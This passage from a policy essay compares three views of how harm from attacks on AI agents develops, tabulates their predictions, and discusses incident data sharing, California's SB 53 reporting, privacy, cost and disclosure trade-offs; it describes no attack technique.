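Better data would help settle the dispute only if supporters of each view say in advance what they expect. The table lists their predictions for attacks on AI systems over the next several years.

| | Accumulation view | Absorption view | Single-event view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per use | Stays level or rises, because each attack costs more to repair | Falls as defences improve | Swings widely, with a few very bad years |
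| Size of losses | Small and moderate losses cause most of the damage | Limits on agents keep even the largest losses bearable | The largest 1% of attacks cause most of the harm |
| Joint failures | Different kinds of failure make each other worse | Rare, and defenders contain them quickly | A few outbreaks account for most victims |
| Recovery time | Lengthens with repeated attacks | Stays level or shortens | Changes little until a severe failure |
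| Trust | Recovers only partly after each attack | Returns within months, or settles at a sensible level of caution | Drops sharply after a severe failure, and little otherwise |
| Result that would count against the view | Attacks increase for several years, but recovery times do not | Losses per transaction are still rising after five years, even in payments | The largest attacks' share of harm keeps falling as researchers count small losses better |

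Recovery time is the best measure for telling accumulation from absorption, because the two views predict opposite trends in it. Strong links between failures would fit both accumulation and the single-event view. To tell those two apart, investigators could trace severe attacks back to their first step and count how many began with a minor failure.

### Who holds the data

Few of these measurements are possible with one organisation's records:

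- Harm per use requires task counts from the companies that run agents and loss figures from banks and victims.
- The size of losses requires insurers' claims, together with surveys of people who never made a claim.
- Joint failures require AI developers to compare the attacks they have seen.
- Recovery time requires the records of the banks, hospitals and public offices that do the repairs.
- Trust requires surveys that question the same people before and after an attack, so someone has to begin before anything has happened.

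AI developers are usually the first to see signs of danger but, as Gomez and colleagues point out, have the least incentive to report them. The people who could judge the harm often cannot see what caused it. The researchers consider this an argument for mandatory reporting.

Incident reports can be mandatory without being public. California's are exempt from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) reports that the versions shared with lawmakers and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences the reports will have. From 2027, the state must publish an anonymized yearly summary, but only of critical safety incidents, so it will contain almost nothing about minor failures.

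Privacy is a serious objection to sharing more. An agent's records may contain medical questions, family arguments and bank details, and a central store of them would attract thieves. Li and colleagues warn that safety monitoring must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance, and recommend collecting little data, keeping it briefly and asking for consent. For most of the measurements above, companies could share weekly counts by type of attack and size of loss without sharing the conversations. Tracing a severe attack to its origin would require more detail, but for far fewer cases.

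Li and colleagues treat cost as the main objection to long-term studies, which could also delay useful products. They would match the amount of study to the risk, so a tool for one isolated task would need less than a permanent personal adviser. By the same reasoning, an agent that compares hotel prices might need only a yearly count of complaints, while one that approves benefit payments should have continuous monitoring.

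Publishing details of attacks can also help attackers. SB 53 lets the state withhold information that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity, which is sensible for a jailbreak that still works. The argument for withholding totals is much weaker. A criminal who knows that a company had 70 successful attacks last week does not learn how to carry out the next one, though he might learn which company is the easiest target.

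Reported totals can also make the companies that search hardest for attacks look less safe. If one company suffers 1,000 hijackings and finds half of them, it reports 500. A rival that suffers 4,000 and finds 5% reports 200 and appears safer. Regulators could correct for this by planting the same harmless test attacks at both companies and publishing the share each detects.
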